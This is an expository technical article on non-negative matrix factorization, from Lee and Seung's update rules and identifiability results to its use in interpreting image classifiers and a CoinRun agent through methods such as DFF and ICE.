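# Non-negative matrix factorization as a tool for decomposing neural network activations

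## How non-negative matrix factorization works, and what Lee and Seung showed in 1999

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative numbers as a sum of a few non-negative patterns. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, traces the method to a 1994 paper by Paatero and Tapper, and its popularity to a 1999 article by Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung. Lee and Seung used it to break photographs of faces into parts such as noses and mouths, and an encyclopedia into topics. It has since spread to other fields, including air-pollution control and music analysis. Researchers who study artificial neural networks use it to find groups of neurons that activate together, hoping that each group represents something a person can name.

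A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. For each input, a neuron computes one number, its activation, which measures how strongly it fires. Recording one layer's activations over many inputs gives a table, the activation matrix A, with one row per observation and one column per neuron. An observation can be a position in an image, a crop of an image, or a token (a word or piece of a word). In some networks activations are never negative, so NMF applies directly.

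Suppose A has n rows and d columns. The user picks a number k, the rank, and NMF looks for two smaller matrices, H with n rows and k columns and W with k rows and d columns, such that

A ≈ HW, with every entry of H and W zero or positive.

Each row of W is a factor, a set of weights on the neurons that is also a direction in the space of possible activations. Each entry of H is a coefficient, the amount of one factor in one observation. Lee and Seung put the observations in columns and write V ≈ WH, so their formulation differs from the one used here only in that the matrices are transposed.

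### A small example

Three observations of three neurons might give the activations (2,1,0), (0,1,2) and (2,2,2). Two factors, (2,1,0) and (0,1,2), rebuild all three observations exactly. The first two observations are the factors themselves, with coefficients (1,0) and (0,1), and the third is their sum, with coefficients (1,1).

Principal component analysis (PCA), the usual older method, looks instead for perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Without centring (first subtracting each column's average), it gives the directions (1,1,1) and (1,0,−1) for this table, which also rebuild it exactly. But (0,1,2) is now (1,1,1) minus (1,0,−1), and (1,0,−1) contains a negative activation, which no observation has. It is a contrast between two neurons, so it is hard to read as a group that fires together.

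### Finding the factors

Finding H and W such that A ≈ HW requires a measure of error. Lee and Seung analysed two in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000). One is the squared error, the sum of (A − HW)² over all entries. The other, which they had used in 1999, comes from modelling each entry of A as a random count with a Poisson distribution whose average is the matching entry of HW. The best H and W are then the ones that make the observed table most likely, which means maximising the sum of A log(HW) − HW over all entries.

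Squared error and the Poisson measure weight mistakes differently. Rebuilding a 0 as a 1 adds as much to the squared error as rebuilding a 100 as a 101. Under the Poisson measure, written as a divergence that is zero for a perfect fit, the first mistake adds 1 and the second about 0.005. Gillis notes that squared error implicitly assumes Gaussian noise, which is not always reasonable for tables full of zeros, such as word counts.

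The algorithm starts from random positive matrices and improves H and W in turn. For squared error the rules are

H ← H × (AWᵀ) / (HWWᵀ)

W ← W × (HᵀA) / (HᵀHW)

where the multiplication by the ratio and the division work entry by entry. In the rule for H, AWᵀ measures how much each observation overlaps with each factor, and HWWᵀ measures the same overlap for the current reconstruction HW. If the reconstruction contains too little of a factor, the ratio exceeds 1 and the coefficient grows.

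For example, suppose the observation is (2,2,2), the factors are fixed at (2,1,0) and (0,1,2), and the coefficients start at (2,1), which gives the reconstruction (4,3,2). The observation's dot products with the factors are 6 and 6, and the reconstruction's are 11 and 7, so the rule multiplies the first coefficient by 6/11 and the second by 6/7. The new coefficients are about (1.09, 0.86), and the squared error falls from 5 to 0.12. Repeating the step brings the coefficients towards (1,1), where both ratios equal 1 and the coefficients stop changing.

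The update multiplies a positive number by a non-negative ratio, so the result cannot be negative and the constraint holds automatically. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the slope, which can make an entry negative. Lee and Seung showed that their rule is gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry, chosen so that the subtraction becomes a multiplication. The rule for the Poisson measure also multiplies each coefficient by a ratio, in this case the average ratio of actual to reconstructed activation, with each neuron weighted by its share in the factor.

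Because these steps are not small, it takes a proof to show that they don't increase the error. At each step, the proof constructs a simpler function that equals the error at the current values and is never below it elsewhere. The update moves to the minimum of that function. The error there is no higher than the simpler function's value, which is no higher than the error at the start of the step.

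The proof does not guarantee the best factorization. With W fixed, the error is a convex function of H, with a single valley, and the same holds for W with H fixed. The error is not convex in both together, so different random starts can end in different places. Lee and Seung therefore claimed only a local optimum, but their proof does not establish even that. In *On the Convergence of Multiplicative Update Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2007), Lin pointed out that an error that never rises can still settle at a point that is not a local optimum. This can happen because an entry that reaches zero stays there whatever ratio it is multiplied by, even where raising it would lower the error. Lin's modified algorithm adds tiny positive constants to the update step and guarantees that any limit satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. After 50 seconds on a set of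 face images, its error was 918, nearly as low as the original algorithm's 907.

Vavasis (2007) proved in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* that exact NMF is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. That result applies when k, the number of factors, can grow with the problem. Vandaele (2026) proved in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that finding the factorization with the least squared error is NP-hard even with two factors. With one factor it is easy, because the best unconstrained answer can be chosen to be non-negative. In practice, people run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the best result.

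### Faces and encyclopedia articles

Lee and Seung's face data consisted of 2,429 frontal photographs, aligned by hand and reduced to 19 by 19 pixels. The observations are photographs, and the 361 columns are pixels instead of neurons. They used 49 factors, so H and W together hold about 16% as many numbers as the original table. They also computed 49 factors from the same images with PCA and with k-means (which they call vector quantization), a clustering method that represents each observation by a single prototype.

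Each factor assigns a weight to every pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. The k-means factors were whole faces, and the PCA factors were "eigenfaces", some of which resembled distorted whole faces. The NMF factors were small local patches showing several versions of mouths, noses and other features in different places and shapes. Most entries in both the factors and the coefficients were zero, so each patch covered little of the image and each face used only some of the patches. Lee and Seung called this a parts-based representation, in which a whole is described as a sum of local pieces with nothing subtracted.

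Gillis explains that zeros appear because entries that an unconstrained fit would push below zero stop at zero instead. When the algorithm has properly converged, every entry is either zero or at a point where the slope of the error is zero.

For the text experiment, Lee and Seung counted words in 30,991 articles of the Grolier encyclopedia. They removed the 430 most common words, such as "the" and "and", and kept the next 15,276. With 200 factors, each factor was a list of words that tend to occur in the same articles. One gave high weight to "court", "government" and "supreme", another to "president", "congress" and "elected", and the algorithm reconstructed the article on the US Constitution by adding these two, among others. The word "lead" had a high weight in two factors, one with "metal", "copper" and "steel" and the other with "person", "rules" and "law", although the input did not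 mark the word's two senses. k-means would have assigned each article to a single topic, and PCA would have described each article with all 200 factors, some of them in negative amounts.

These results are striking, but Lee and Seung presented them as montages of images and lists of words for readers to judge by eye, with no score for how part-like a factor is.

### One factorization under different constraints

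Lee and Seung explained the contrast by writing every method as the same product HW and comparing the constraints each places on the two matrices. Independent component analysis (ICA), which makes the coefficients as statistically independent as possible, can be written this way too.

| Method | Coefficients H | Factors W | Factors found in faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | one 1 per row, otherwise 0 | free; each is the average of a cluster | whole-face prototypes |
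| PCA | perpendicular columns, either sign | perpendicular rows of length 1, either sign | eigenfaces |
| ICA | columns as independent as possible, either sign | either sign | whole faces |
| NMF | zero or positive | zero or positive | mouths, noses and other parts |

In the small example, k-means with two prototypes has to group (2,2,2) with one of the other rows. Grouping it with (2,1,0) replaces both rows with their average, (2, 1.5, 1), for a total squared error of 2.5, while NMF and PCA have none. In general, PCA without centring fits at least as closely as NMF for the same k, since it solves the same squared-error problem without the restriction on signs. That restriction can make NMF's fit worse, but it makes the factors easier to interpret.

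Researchers who apply these methods to neural networks have kept the scheme. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) states that methods for extracting concepts from activations "only differ in their constraints", and *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) adds sparse autoencoders to the list. According to *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), k-means gives extremely sparse coefficients on activations, PCA gives dense ones, and NMF gives something in between. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) objects that PCA can reconstruct negative values for neurons that never produce them.

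Lee and Seung objected to ICA because it assumes independent coefficients, so it cannot represent parts that are likely to occur together, such as the parts of a face. When they applied ICA to the faces, it produced whole-face images. Another version of ICA makes the basis images independent instead of the coefficients. This gives more local images, but representing each face then requires all of them, in combinations that largely cancel.

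### When non-negativity yields parts

Lee and Seung did not claim that the non-negativity constraint is enough on its own. They expected trouble with highly articulated objects and with objects seen from very different viewpoints, which they thought would probably need models with several levels of hidden variables.

NMF does not learn parts from every set of face photographs. Hoyer's *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (2004) repeated the 1999 experiment and got the same parts, but on a second face collection, the ORL database, the factors spread over the whole face, as Li and colleagues had found in 2001. They attributed the difference mainly to the ORL faces being less carefully aligned, so that a given pixel is not reliably part of a mouth. The 1999 result therefore depended partly on how well the photographs were aligned. On small patches of natural scenes,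 NMF produced round blobs instead of the oriented edges that image processing normally relies on.

There is a deeper problem, which would remain with perfect data and a perfect algorithm. Take two observations, (3,2,1) and (1,2,3). They can serve as their own factors, with coefficients (1,0) and (0,1). Or they can be sums of the factors from the earlier example:

(3,2,1) = 1.5 × (2,1,0) + 0.5 × (0,1,2)

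(1,2,3) = 0.5 × (2,1,0) + 1.5 × (0,1,2)

Both factorizations are exact and non-negative, and there are infinitely many others between them. All of them have zero reconstruction error, so the error gives no basis for choosing one, yet someone reading the factors as groups of neurons would describe the network differently in each case.

In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), Donoho and Stodden explained this geometrically. Each observation is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and the non-negative combinations of the factors fill a cone whose edges are the factors. The cone must contain all the data and stay inside the region where no coordinate is negative. If every entry of the data is strictly positive, as with (3,2,1) and (1,2,3), no point touches the region's boundary, and the cone has room to widen or narrow. Zeros in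 the data reduce that room. The table with (2,1,0), (0,1,2) and (2,2,2) has only one exact factorization into two factors, apart from their order and scale, because (2,1,0) and (0,1,2) lie on the boundary and the cone cannot widen past them.

They then proved that NMF recovers the true parts of a set of images under three conditions:

- every image is a non-negative sum of parts, each in one of several positions;
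- every part in every position has some pixel that belongs to it alone;
- the collection contains every combination of positions.

They tested this on 256 drawings of a swimmer with a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm found all 16 combinations of limb and position, though faint copies of the torso appeared in several factors. The torso violates the conditions because it is in every image. Each limb is in exactly one of its four positions in every image, so adding the torso to all four factors for one limb reconstructs it every time, and the data don't determine which limb's factors should include it. NMF recovered the 16 limb positions as separate factors, with nothing to connect the four positions of the same limb. Lee and Seung had expected roughly this limit for articulated objects.

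Few real collections contain every combination, and later results require weaker conditions. Some rely on separability, which in its simplest form means that for each factor, some observation contains only that factor. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, describe a milder condition called "sufficiently scattered". The rows of H need not include these pure cases, but they must spread widely enough for their cone to contain a round cone that touches every wall of the non-negative region. If both H and W meet this condition, plain NMF has one solution, up to the order and scale of the factors. Fu and colleagues also showed that only H has to meet it if one chooses the exact factorization that minimises a determinant computed from W. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) relies on the same condition. All these guarantees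 assume that the table equals HW exactly, which will rarely be true of recorded activations.

Hoyer's remedy was to let the user say what kind of answer is wanted. For a list x of n numbers, define

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

which is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries are equal. The factor (2,1,0) scores 0.53 and (3,2,1) scores 0.18, so a demand for sparse factors would settle the ambiguity above in favour of (2,1,0) and (0,1,2). The algorithm takes a gradient step and then moves each constrained factor, or each column of H, to the nearest non-negative one with the required sparseness.

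On the ORL faces, raising the sparseness of the factors from 0.5 to 0.75 changed them from global images to local parts. On the natural scenes, setting the sparseness of the coefficients to 0.85 produced oriented edges. Sparseness can also have the opposite effect, as when Hoyer obtained whole faces from the well-aligned 1999 images by making the coefficients sparse instead of the factors. The user therefore partly decides whether NMF finds parts, and needs a reason from outside the data for that choice.

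### Choosing the rank

The rank k is another such decision. It matters less in PCA, where adding a direction leaves the earlier ones unchanged. In NMF, increasing k can change all the factors. For the three-row example, the best factor with k = 1 is (1,1,1), but with k = 2 the factors are (2,1,0) and (0,1,2), and (1,1,1) is no longer among them.

If k is too small, NMF merges or drops real components. If k is too large, the extra factors are redundant and the result becomes more sensitive to noise and to the random start (He and Gu, 2026, *Automatic Model-Order Selection for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization via Column $\ell_{2,0}$ Regularization*). Researchers commonly choose k by trying several values and looking for a bend in the error curve, factors that recur from run to run, or low error on held-out data. He and Gu object that these methods need many runs and can depend on the start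 and on the chosen threshold. They propose starting with too many factors and adding a penalty for each one in use.

Checking whether the factors are stable can at least expose a bad choice of rank. *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026), a study of 92 library events, tested every rank from 2 to 7 and chose 3. For each rank, it left out one year at a time, then checked how well the factors from the other years reconstructed that year's events and whether the factors themselves had changed.

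## Neuron groups and heat maps in image classifiers

The activations of many image classifiers are non-negative, as NMF requires, because each neuron applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(x, 0), to the weighted sum x of its inputs. ReLU turns every negative sum into exactly zero, and the many resulting zeros leave less room for the alternative factorizations that Donoho and Stodden described.

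### From a block of activations to a heat map

Most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional networks, which run the same set of detectors, called channels, at every position on a grid over the image. For one image, a layer outputs a block of numbers whose height and width are those of the grid and whose depth is the number of channels. In VGG-19, a widely used classifier of the time, the last convolutional layer outputs a block of 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

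Researchers turn the block into an activation matrix by listing the positions one below another, which gives 196 rows and 512 columns. After NMF, each row of W is a weighted group of channels. Each column of H holds 196 coefficients, one per position. Putting these back on the 14 by 14 grid gives a heat map of where the corresponding group is active.

In a small example, a grid with four positions and three channels has activations (2,1,0) at the top left, (2,2,2) at the top right, (0,0,0) at the bottom left and (0,1,2) at the bottom right. The factors from the earlier example, (2,1,0) and (0,1,2), reproduce these activations exactly. The first factor has a coefficient of 1 at both top positions and 0 elsewhere, so its heat map is the top row. The second factor's heat map is the right column, and the two overlap at the top right.

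Flattening discards the layout of the grid, so shuffling the rows would give the same factors. If a heat map still forms a compact patch over an animal's head, the compactness comes from the network's activations, since nothing in NMF favours neighbouring positions.

### Who did it first

Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann (2017), in *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, applied elastic NMF to the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, one image at a time. Elastic NMF minimizes the squared error plus penalties on the size of the entries in H and W. They used seven factors for photographs of six driving-related classes and five for photographs of cars, enough to account for 95% of the variation in the activations.

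Kolouri and colleagues ran a blob detector on the heat maps to find salient patches of the image, passed each patch through the network, and clustered the patches by their average activations in several layers. Some clusters grouped wheels, legs, hands or hats, although no one had labelled them. Adding a count of each image's clusters to VGG-19's features raised accuracy from 85.2% to 91.5% on the driving classes and from 62.5% to 73.2% on 196 types of car. With three newer networks, accuracy on the driving classes rose by less than one percentage point. The experiment does not separate the contribution of NMF from that of the clustering.

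A year later, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, added to earlier work by factorizing the activations of many images together and scoring the factors against hand-labelled objects and parts. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had proposed applying NMF to the activations of a trained network, but Kolouri and colleagues had already done it, as had Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (March 2018).

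### Groups computed for one image

Olah and colleagues wanted to build interfaces that let a person see what the classifier GoogLeNet detects in an image and how that leads to its answer. One layer has tens of thousands of neurons, if each channel at each position counts as one, which is too many to show. Adding up each channel over all positions still leaves hundreds of channels and loses where they fired, while adding up the channels at each position loses what they detected. But many channels and positions activate together, so a few NMF groups can summarise the layer and keep some of the information about both what was detected and where.

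They displayed each group as a heat map with an icon made by feature visualization, which starts with an image of noise and repeatedly adjusts it to activate the group more strongly. The icon shows viewers what the group responds to, so the group doesn't need a verbal label.

The interface also estimates how much each group contributed to an output class such as "Labrador retriever". This estimate, called an attribution, multiplies each activation by its gradient, the rate at which the class score changes with that activation. Suppose a group accounts for activations of (2, 1, 0) at one position and the gradients there are (0.5, −0.2, 1). The group's attribution at that position is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 1 = 0.8, and its total attribution is the sum over all positions. This is a linear approximation, so it can be wrong where the class score does not change linearly with the activations.

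Olah and colleagues suggested factorizing activations to show what the network detected, gradients to show what would change the output, and attributions to show what caused the current output. Gradients and attributions can be negative, so plain NMF does not apply to them directly.

Groups computed separately for two layers may not fit together, so the authors also tried to make an earlier layer's groups combine naturally into a later layer's groups. They first computed the attribution of every neuron in the earlier layer to each of the later layer's groups. They then split each activation into one entry per later group, in proportion to the absolute size of its attributions. For example, an activation of 6 with attributions of 2 and −1 to two later groups would become 4 and 2. They factorized this wider matrix and merged the split columns to get groups for the original layer. As a side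 effect, a channel tends to end up in separate factors if it has different effects in different places. The authors were not confident that this was the best way to define compatibility and expected that later work might replace it.

They argued only briefly for NMF over other factorizations. They acknowledged that the non-negativity constraint makes the groups less efficient at representing the activations, but wrote that in their experience it makes the groups "seem more independent and semantically meaningful". They reported no measurement of either quality.

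They called the interfaces speculative and discussed whether users should trust them. They chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, but even there they found many neurons without a clear meaning, including some that respond to a mixture of ideas such as cats and cars. An icon represents these neurons poorly. They also noted recent evidence that many attribution methods are unreliable. They considered attribution between adjacent layers well founded, because the mapping there is close to linear, and thought attribution to high-level features near the output was more consistent than attribution to the input.

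### Factors shared across images

Olah and colleagues computed new groups for every image and thought that one image's groups would not work well on another. For the same k, the best factors for a single image fit it at least as closely as factors shared with other images. But because the groups are computed separately, group 3 in one photograph has no defined relation to group 3 in the next.

Deep Feature Factorization (DFF), by Collins and colleagues, instead stacks the flattened blocks of all the images in a set into one tall matrix and factorizes it once. The images then share one W, and each factor gives one heat map per image. If the same factor is active on the heads of two elephants, the network represents those two regions in a similar way. The method needs no labels. On one graphics card, it could process over 6,000 images at once with five factors, in under a millisecond per image.

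Their first tests used iCoseg, a collection of small image sets that each show the same subject on one occasion. They took five sets, outlined the parts by hand, and factorized VGG-19's last convolutional layer with k from 1 to 4. For the gymnasts, one factor covered most of the body. Two factors separated the midsection from the limbs, three distinguished arms from legs, and the fourth covered the beam. The factors divided the elephants in a similar way, into legs, torso, back and head.

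To score a factor, the authors turned its heat maps into masks by keeping the highest quarter of the values in the set. They then matched the factor with every labelled part that was more than half covered by the masks. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the masks and the matched parts share as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

| k | Gymnasts: matched parts and IoU | Elephants: matched parts and IoU |
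|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole body 43 | whole body 65 |
| 2 | torso and waist 35; arms, legs and head 20 | torso, back and head 59; torso and legs 35 |
| 3 | torso and waist 38; legs 33; arms and head 22 | back and head 46; torso 25; legs 21 |
| 4 | torso and waist 40; legs 37; torso, arms and head 33; background 14 | torso, back and head 58; head 36; torso 20; legs 16 |

Collins and colleagues took these decompositions as evidence that the network's activations form a hierarchy, with clusters for parts inside clusters for objects. NMF does not force such an order, because raising k can change every factor, so the pattern does reflect something about the network. But it is not a strict hierarchy, since at k = 4 one elephant factor again covers the torso, back and head together, while two others cover the head and the torso separately. Collins and colleagues also warned that a single factor may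 cover the background instead of the object.

Some factors were more specific than the labels. In photographs of motorbikes, two of three factors matched "wheel", and the heat maps showed that one covered the top of the wheel and the other the bottom. With four factors, one picked out people, who appear in 60% of those photographs. The method also worked on pyramids and the Taj Mahal, which are not among the classes the network was trained to recognize.

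### How good the heat maps were

DFF's iCoseg results on whole objects were mixed. On the gymnasts it scored 43, against 94 for an earlier method designed to separate objects from their backgrounds. It was also far behind on the Taj Mahal (41 against 91) and the Statue of Liberty (49 against 94). It scored 65 against 75 on the elephants, and on the pyramids it equalled the only earlier result listed, 57.

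The heat maps are coarse because neighbouring positions in VGG-19's last layer are 16 pixels apart. Collins and colleagues sharpened them with a conditional random field, which adjusts each pixel's label to agree with similar pixels nearby. This raised the scores to 52 for the gymnasts and 76 for the elephants, just above the best earlier result. Different versions of VGG gave similar part scores, but ResNet-101, a deeper and newer network, gave distinctly lower ones.

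A larger test used PASCAL VOC 2007, with 20 object classes and between 69 and 2,008 photographs per class. The authors ran DFF with one factor on each class, drew a box around the largest active region, and counted a success if the box's IoU with a true box was above 50%. The mean success rate was 42.87%, or 43.51% after refinement, compared with 41.97% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Before refinement, success rates ranged from 4% for chairs to 79% for cats.

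That comparison left out a stronger method. In May 2017, Wei, Zhang and colleagues had reached 46.9% on the same selection of images in *Deep Descriptor Transforming for Image Co-Localization* by applying PCA to VGG-19's activations. They subtracted the average activation, took the direction of greatest variance, and treated positions with positive values along it as the object and positions with negative values as background. Their second component separated dogs' heads from their torsos, so NMF was not the only method that could find parts.

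The VOC test could not have shown an advantage for non-negativity, because with a single factor the constraint has no effect and DFF is the same as PCA without centring. The gap between the two methods may come from the centring or from the threshold. Wei and colleagues could use zero as a natural cut-off, whereas DFF kept a quarter of the values regardless of object size.

These figures are now dated. The method in *DADO* (2025), which also locates objects without labels, reached 78.3% on VOC 2007. That score is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because recent tests such as those in *Ensemble Foreground Management for Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2025) use all 5,011 images and accept a match with any labelled object.

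Finding an object's parts is a better test of NMF, because it requires more than one factor. Collins and colleagues ran DFF with three factors on photographs of cows and horses, and looked at the heat maps for only five of the roughly 140 images before naming the factors. They compared the result with a compositional model that had learned from labelled parts and had built-in assumptions about the parts' size and symmetry.

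| Part | DFF | DFF, refined | Supervised compositional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow: head | 40.53 | 45.20 | 41.55 |
| Cow: neck and torso | 59.48 | 58.87 | 60.98 |
| Cow: legs | 21.57 | 24.60 | 30.98 |
| Horse: head | 28.85 | 31.05 | 47.21 |
| Horse: neck and torso | 54.77 | 53.18 | 66.74 |
| Horse: legs | 28.94 | 28.81 | 38.18 |

For cows, DFF's results are impressive for a method that used no part labels. It scored nearly as high on the torso and, after refinement, higher on the head. For horses, it scored lower on every part and was still 16 points behind on the head after refinement.

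Choudhury, Laina and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction*, compared DFF with k-means, a simpler method, on ten classes. They used normalized mutual information, which measures how much one division of the pixels reveals about another. DFF scored between 9 and 19 out of 100, and k-means between 33 and 44. The comparison favoured k-means because it received the true outline of each object and only had to divide the interior, while DFF had to find the object as well. On photographs of birds, where they scored both methods only on the bird itself, DFF got 32.4 and k-means 34.9. K-means was therefore at least as good, but most of its large lead on the ten classes probably came from the outlines.

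In *SCOPS*, Hung, Jampani and colleagues (2019) kept the idea of rebuilding activations from a few non-negative factors but trained a network to predict the heat maps. This let them add requirements, such as that each part be compact and move with the object when the image is shifted or rotated. When they used the centres of the parts to predict facial landmarks in unaligned photographs, the error was 15.0% of the distance between the eyes, against 31.3% for DFF. Choudhury and colleagues later criticised this type of measure, because on birds a method that located only the throat would have beaten the previous best.

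Hung and colleagues also objected that DFF has to factorize the entire collection at once and leaves no separate model to run on a new image. This objection applies more to the published procedure than to NMF, because one can keep W fixed and fit only the new image's coefficients, which is a convex problem. The classifier in *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) uses fixed factors of this kind, computed once from image patches and reused for every image.

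### Weights and a game-playing agent

Olah's collaborators later factorized the connections between neurons as well as their activations. The weights into one neuron of a convolutional layer also form a block, with a height, a width and one channel for each input. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) reduced the input channels to three factors and displayed them as red, green and blue, so that a person could check the spatial structure of many neurons at a glance. Because weights can be negative, they used a variant called one-sided NMF. In another example, two factors, one for fine texture and one for coarse, largely explained the weights into six neurons that detect a boundary between the two textures.

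Voss and colleagues listed several drawbacks of factorization. A factor can mix unrelated or even opposite detectors. The network applies its ReLU to individual neurons, so a description in terms of factors no longer matches the computation. And if each neuron's weights are factored separately, the results are hard to combine into a description of the whole network.

The most direct test of whether factors matter to a network's behaviour is in *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The researchers sampled a few thousand frames and computed one set of factors for all of them. Factorizing the activations of one layer gave factors that responded to features such as coins, buzzsaws and the edges of platforms. With only a few factors, factorizing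 attributions instead usually picked out more relevant objects, because an attribution also reflects whether a neuron's response affects the output. Because attributions can be negative, the researchers separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows.

Most of the factors put nearly all their weight on a single channel. In this small network, with 32 channels in the layer, NMF mainly selected the important channels and had little to group.

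Hilton and colleagues then edited the network to remove one factor at a time. They changed the next layer's weights so that the component of the activations along that factor had no effect. Over 10,000 levels, removing the buzzsaw factor raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, with almost no change in other failures. Removing the factor for enemies moving left raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Losses to enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, though enemies can change direction.

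The agent could still detect buzzsaws to some extent. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent lost 32.2% of levels to them, so the network must also have detected them in ways that this factor did not capture.

The factors were also much harder to interpret when the agent had trained on few levels. Two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of the factors interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, and between 70% and 96% in networks trained on 100,000. The authors called the ratings subjective and noisy, and the raters could sometimes guess which kind of network they were looking at.

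## Explaining a classifier's decisions: ICE and CRAFT

Hilton and colleagues knew the buzzsaw factor mattered because the agent hit more buzzsaws without it. To explain an image classifier in a similar way, one needs to know how much each factor contributes to the class the network chooses. Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE) and Concept Recursive Activation Factorization (CRAFT) both use NMF to compute factors shared by all images of a class, and estimate how much each one matters to the decision. Their developers also tested both methods on people. Researchers call a factor a concept if people can recognise it from the images that activate it most.

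The tests separately check whether people recognise a factor, whether the network uses it, and whether it helps people predict the network's answers. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* gives the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards. A grass factor may help reconstruct the activations, and people may recognise it immediately, even if the network hardly needs it to identify the dog.

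### ACE, the method they set out to improve

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, which finds concepts by clustering image segments. ACE cuts 50 images of a class into segments at three resolutions, so a segment can be a patch of texture, a part of an object or a whole object. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, records its activations in a late layer, and groups the segments with k-means. After discarding segments that fit their cluster badly, it treats each cluster as a concept. A concept's importance is the share of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in the concept's direction. This measure comes from an earlier method, TCAV, which requires people to supply examples of each concept.

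The researchers applied ACE to 100 classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of 50 training images they checked, 48 contained a jersey.

ACE's concepts were easy to recognise. Thirty participants had to find the odd one out among six images, and succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts labelled by hand. When they described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the same word or a synonym.

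ACE's main weakness is that it gives no way to measure what an explanation leaves out. It assigns each segment to at most one cluster and does not turn the clusters back into activations that the network could process.

### How ICE splits a class score

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced the clustering with a factorization, as in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They stack the last convolutional layer's activations for training images of one class, as Collins and colleagues did, and write

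A = HW + R

where R is the residual, the part that the factors fail to rebuild. HW is itself a table of activations, so it can replace A in the rest of the network. The closer the new output is to the original, the higher the explanation's fidelity.

In many classifiers, including ResNet50, the rest of the network is simple. It averages each channel over all positions, multiplies the averages by the class's weights, and adds a constant. These steps are linear, so the class score splits into

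- one contribution per factor, equal to its average coefficient times its weight (the dot product of the factor with the class's weights);
- the contribution of the residual;
- the constant.

The earlier grid has four positions with activations (2,1,0), (2,2,2), (0,0,0) and (0,1,2), so its channel averages are (1,1,1). If the class weights are (3,1,−1) and the constant is zero, the class score is 3. The factor (2,1,0) then has a weight of 7 and (0,1,2) has a weight of −1. Each has an average coefficient of 0.5, so they contribute 3.5 and −0.5, totaling 3. The residual contributes nothing because these factors rebuild the grid exactly. The second factor lowers the class score even though all its entries are non-negative, because class weights can be negative.

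Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, derived a general limit on the error. The rebuilt output differs from the original by at most the reconstruction error times a constant, which measures how steeply the rest of the network can respond to a change in activations. When the rest of the network is linear, the contributions plus its constant term add up exactly to the rebuilt score. This may not hold for earlier layers, where the rest of the network is not linear, so Zhang and colleagues chose the last layer. In earlier layers, a factor's weight also varies from image to image, and ICE can only average it.

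Zhang and colleagues ran the same procedure with PCA and k-means, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on 200 bird classes, using 5 to 50 factors. PCA had the best fidelity and k-means the worst. NMF came close to PCA, but the gap widened with more factors. This order is unsurprising given the methods' constraints.

With at least 30 factors, classifying images from activations rebuilt by NMF or PCA reduced accuracy by 2–5%. Zhang and colleagues suggested that where accurate explanations are essential, people could accept this loss and use the approximate model instead of the original. The explanation would then match the deployed model exactly.

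### Testing whether people recognise the factors

To test recognition, Zhang and colleagues recruited 157 participants online and divided them into nine groups, one for each combination of three methods and three settings. Participants saw an image with one region highlighted and five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by five images, and chose the concept that matched the region. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below that.

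| Setting | NMF | k-means | PCA | NMF against k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | p = 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | p = 0.019 |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | p = 1.00 |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001), but it beat k-means significantly only on Inception-V3. With about 17 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of eight percentage points, so it does not show that NMF and k-means are equal on ResNet50. The k-means baseline also clustered single positions in the feature map, not image segments as ACE does, though Zhang and colleagues assumed that both kinds of clustering would give similar concepts.

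Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, the PCA group reported 78.3% confidence and the NMF group 77.7%, although the NMF group was correct about twice as often. Participants also described each concept in one or two words, and their descriptions agreed about equally well for NMF and k-means in every setting. Agreement was clearly worse for PCA only on birds.

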